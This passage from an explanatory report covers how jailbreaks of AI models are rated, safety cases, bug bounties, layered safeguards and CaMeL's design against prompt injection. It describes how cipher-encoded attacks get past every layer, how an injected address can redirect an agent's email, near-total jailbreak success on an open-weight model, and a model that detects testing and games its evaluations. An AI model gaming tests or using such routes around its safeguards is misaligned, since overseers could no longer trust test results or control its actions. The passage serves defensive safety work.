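The total gives a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if the developer has no quick way to fix the problem, but they can't lower it. A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores.

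Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw would have been serious when no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would now get level 0, because ordinary security scanners detect Log4Shell.

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 might also get level 0, since weaker models could find the same flaws. But a score based only on the examples a researcher happened to try could be too low.

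The first criterion also makes the score depend on other companies' safeguards. Suppose a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can jailbreak for $58. A jailbreak of the better-protected model then gives attackers little they couldn't already get, so the jailbreak's score falls even though the public is in more danger. Scoring this way is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a falling score doesn't mean the overall risk is falling.

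The industry was still working on a common scale for rating jailbreaks in late 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported on November 10 that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a system like the one security teams use to rate software flaws. The proposed system grades a jailbreak's capability gain, its scope and how easy it is to deploy, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria.

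### Safety cases

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to combine test results with other evidence. It can do this in a safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for arguing that a model is unable to cause serious harm through cyberattacks. This argument doesn't depend on safeguards, but it no longer works for a model that has dangerous abilities, such as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI placed at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The developer of such a model has to argue instead that its safeguards are good enough.

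A short safety case for a model with dangerous knowledge of biology might run as follows:

1. Anyone who wanted to make a weapon would need the model's help with many steps, and therefore a universal jailbreak.
2. Three expert teams each spent 500 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and failed.
3. People who attack the model after release won't be more skilled, better funded or more inventive than those teams.
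4. If someone finds a universal jailbreak anyway, the developer will detect and block it within two days, before anyone can get all the help they need.
5. The risk of offering the model for the next six months is therefore acceptable.

Biologists can assess the first premise, tests can establish the second, and the developer can check the fourth by running drills. No test can establish the third, because it is about people who haven't attacked yet and methods that may not exist yet. Reports on known criminal groups could make it more plausible, but they too describe past attackers. A regulator should therefore ask what happens if the third premise is false, since everything then depends on the fourth.

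A safety case can also overstate how much evidence each test adds to the others. Kaur considers a model that detects it is being tested and uses one strategy for all the tests. The results can't reveal more about the model than that strategy does, however many tests the developer runs, so ten clean results might be little more evidence than one.

### Bounties and repair after release

The time a developer takes to find and block a jailbreak can matter as much as how hard the jailbreak is to discover. Suppose attackers together find five universal jailbreaks a year, at random times. If each works for two days before it is blocked, at least one is available on about ten days a year, compared with more than half the year if each works for two months.

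Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting weaknesses, can help a developer learn of a jailbreak before criminals use it. They also continue testing after release, with more people and on the actual product. But someone who finds a jailbreak may be able to sell it for more elsewhere, or may prefer to use it.

In June 2026, Anthropic opened a program for reporting cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 and announced a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary countermeasures for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity.

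Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (August 2026) that researchers still had no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about jailbreaks, although the companies can usually fix one once they know of it. Anthropic's program was a partial answer, because it covered one kind of jailbreak in one model. Reports may also need to reach other developers. Vassilev warns that attackers who find a weakness in one company's system usually soon exploit it in other systems that share it.

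Some attacks will succeed before the developer can block them, so Vassilev also recommends preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly.

### When layers fail together

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards and compare them to an aircraft that can land safely after losing an engine. The benefit depends on whether the layers fail on the same attacks. If each of three layers misses 10% of attacks, and the misses are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if half of each layer's misses are attacks in a cipher that none of the layers can read, then at least 5% of all attacks get past every layer, about 50 times more than if the misses were independent.

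A developer who tests the layers one at a time would measure a 10% miss rate for each in both cases. Only attacks on the whole system would reveal the difference. Testing with some layers switched off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra, also helps, because a strong layer can otherwise hide a weak one.

Layers are less likely to fail together if they examine different things. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's reasoning and internal activity as well as filtering its inputs and outputs. A filter that checks only the answer may miss harmful instructions that the model has encoded, but monitoring the reasoning could catch them if the model wrote them out plainly first. But a request that looks like legitimate medical research could still get past every layer, because each depends on judging the same ambiguous purpose.

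### Limiting what a deceived model can do

A developer can accept that prompt injection will sometimes deceive a model, and limit what the system can do when that happens. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes one such system, CaMeL. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads emails, web pages and other untrusted material, but can't take actions. Conventional software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and checks a security policy before each action.

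Suppose a user asks an agent to send a confidential report to the colleague named in some meeting notes, and an attacker has replaced the colleague's address in the notes. An agent that only plans its steps in advance would still send the report to the attacker, because changing the address doesn't change the plan. CaMeL records that the address came from notes other people can edit, so its policy can block the email or ask the user to confirm the address.

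This protection doesn't depend on recognizing the attack, so clever wording can't stop the software from enforcing its policy. Testers have to check that the software enforces the policy correctly and that the policy forbids the right actions, which is a much smaller job than searching through every possible injection.

With these restrictions, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The loss is modest, but somebody has to write the policies, and a user who gets too many confirmation requests may start approving them without reading them. CaMeL also doesn't stop an attacker from planting false information that the agent then includes in a summary, or protect against jailbreaks, where the harm is in the answer itself.

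### Models that cannot be recalled

After releasing an open-weight model, a developer can publish a safer version but can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. People can also run those copies privately, which prevents the developer from monitoring their use or suspending their accounts.

Open-weight models also tend to be easier to break in the first place. Davies puts the difference from closed systems at about 15 times. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 98% to 100% of attempts, depending on the type of harm. A public jailbreak written for the previous model also worked on V4-Pro without changes. Timm and colleagues later used a jailbroken version of V4-Pro to write many of the harmful requests for their leaderboard.

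The example safety case fails for such a model, because the developer can't promise to block a jailbreak within two days. The developer would have to argue instead that the model couldn't give dangerous help even without safeguards. Tests of that claim need to include attackers who retrain the model, since anyone with the weights can.
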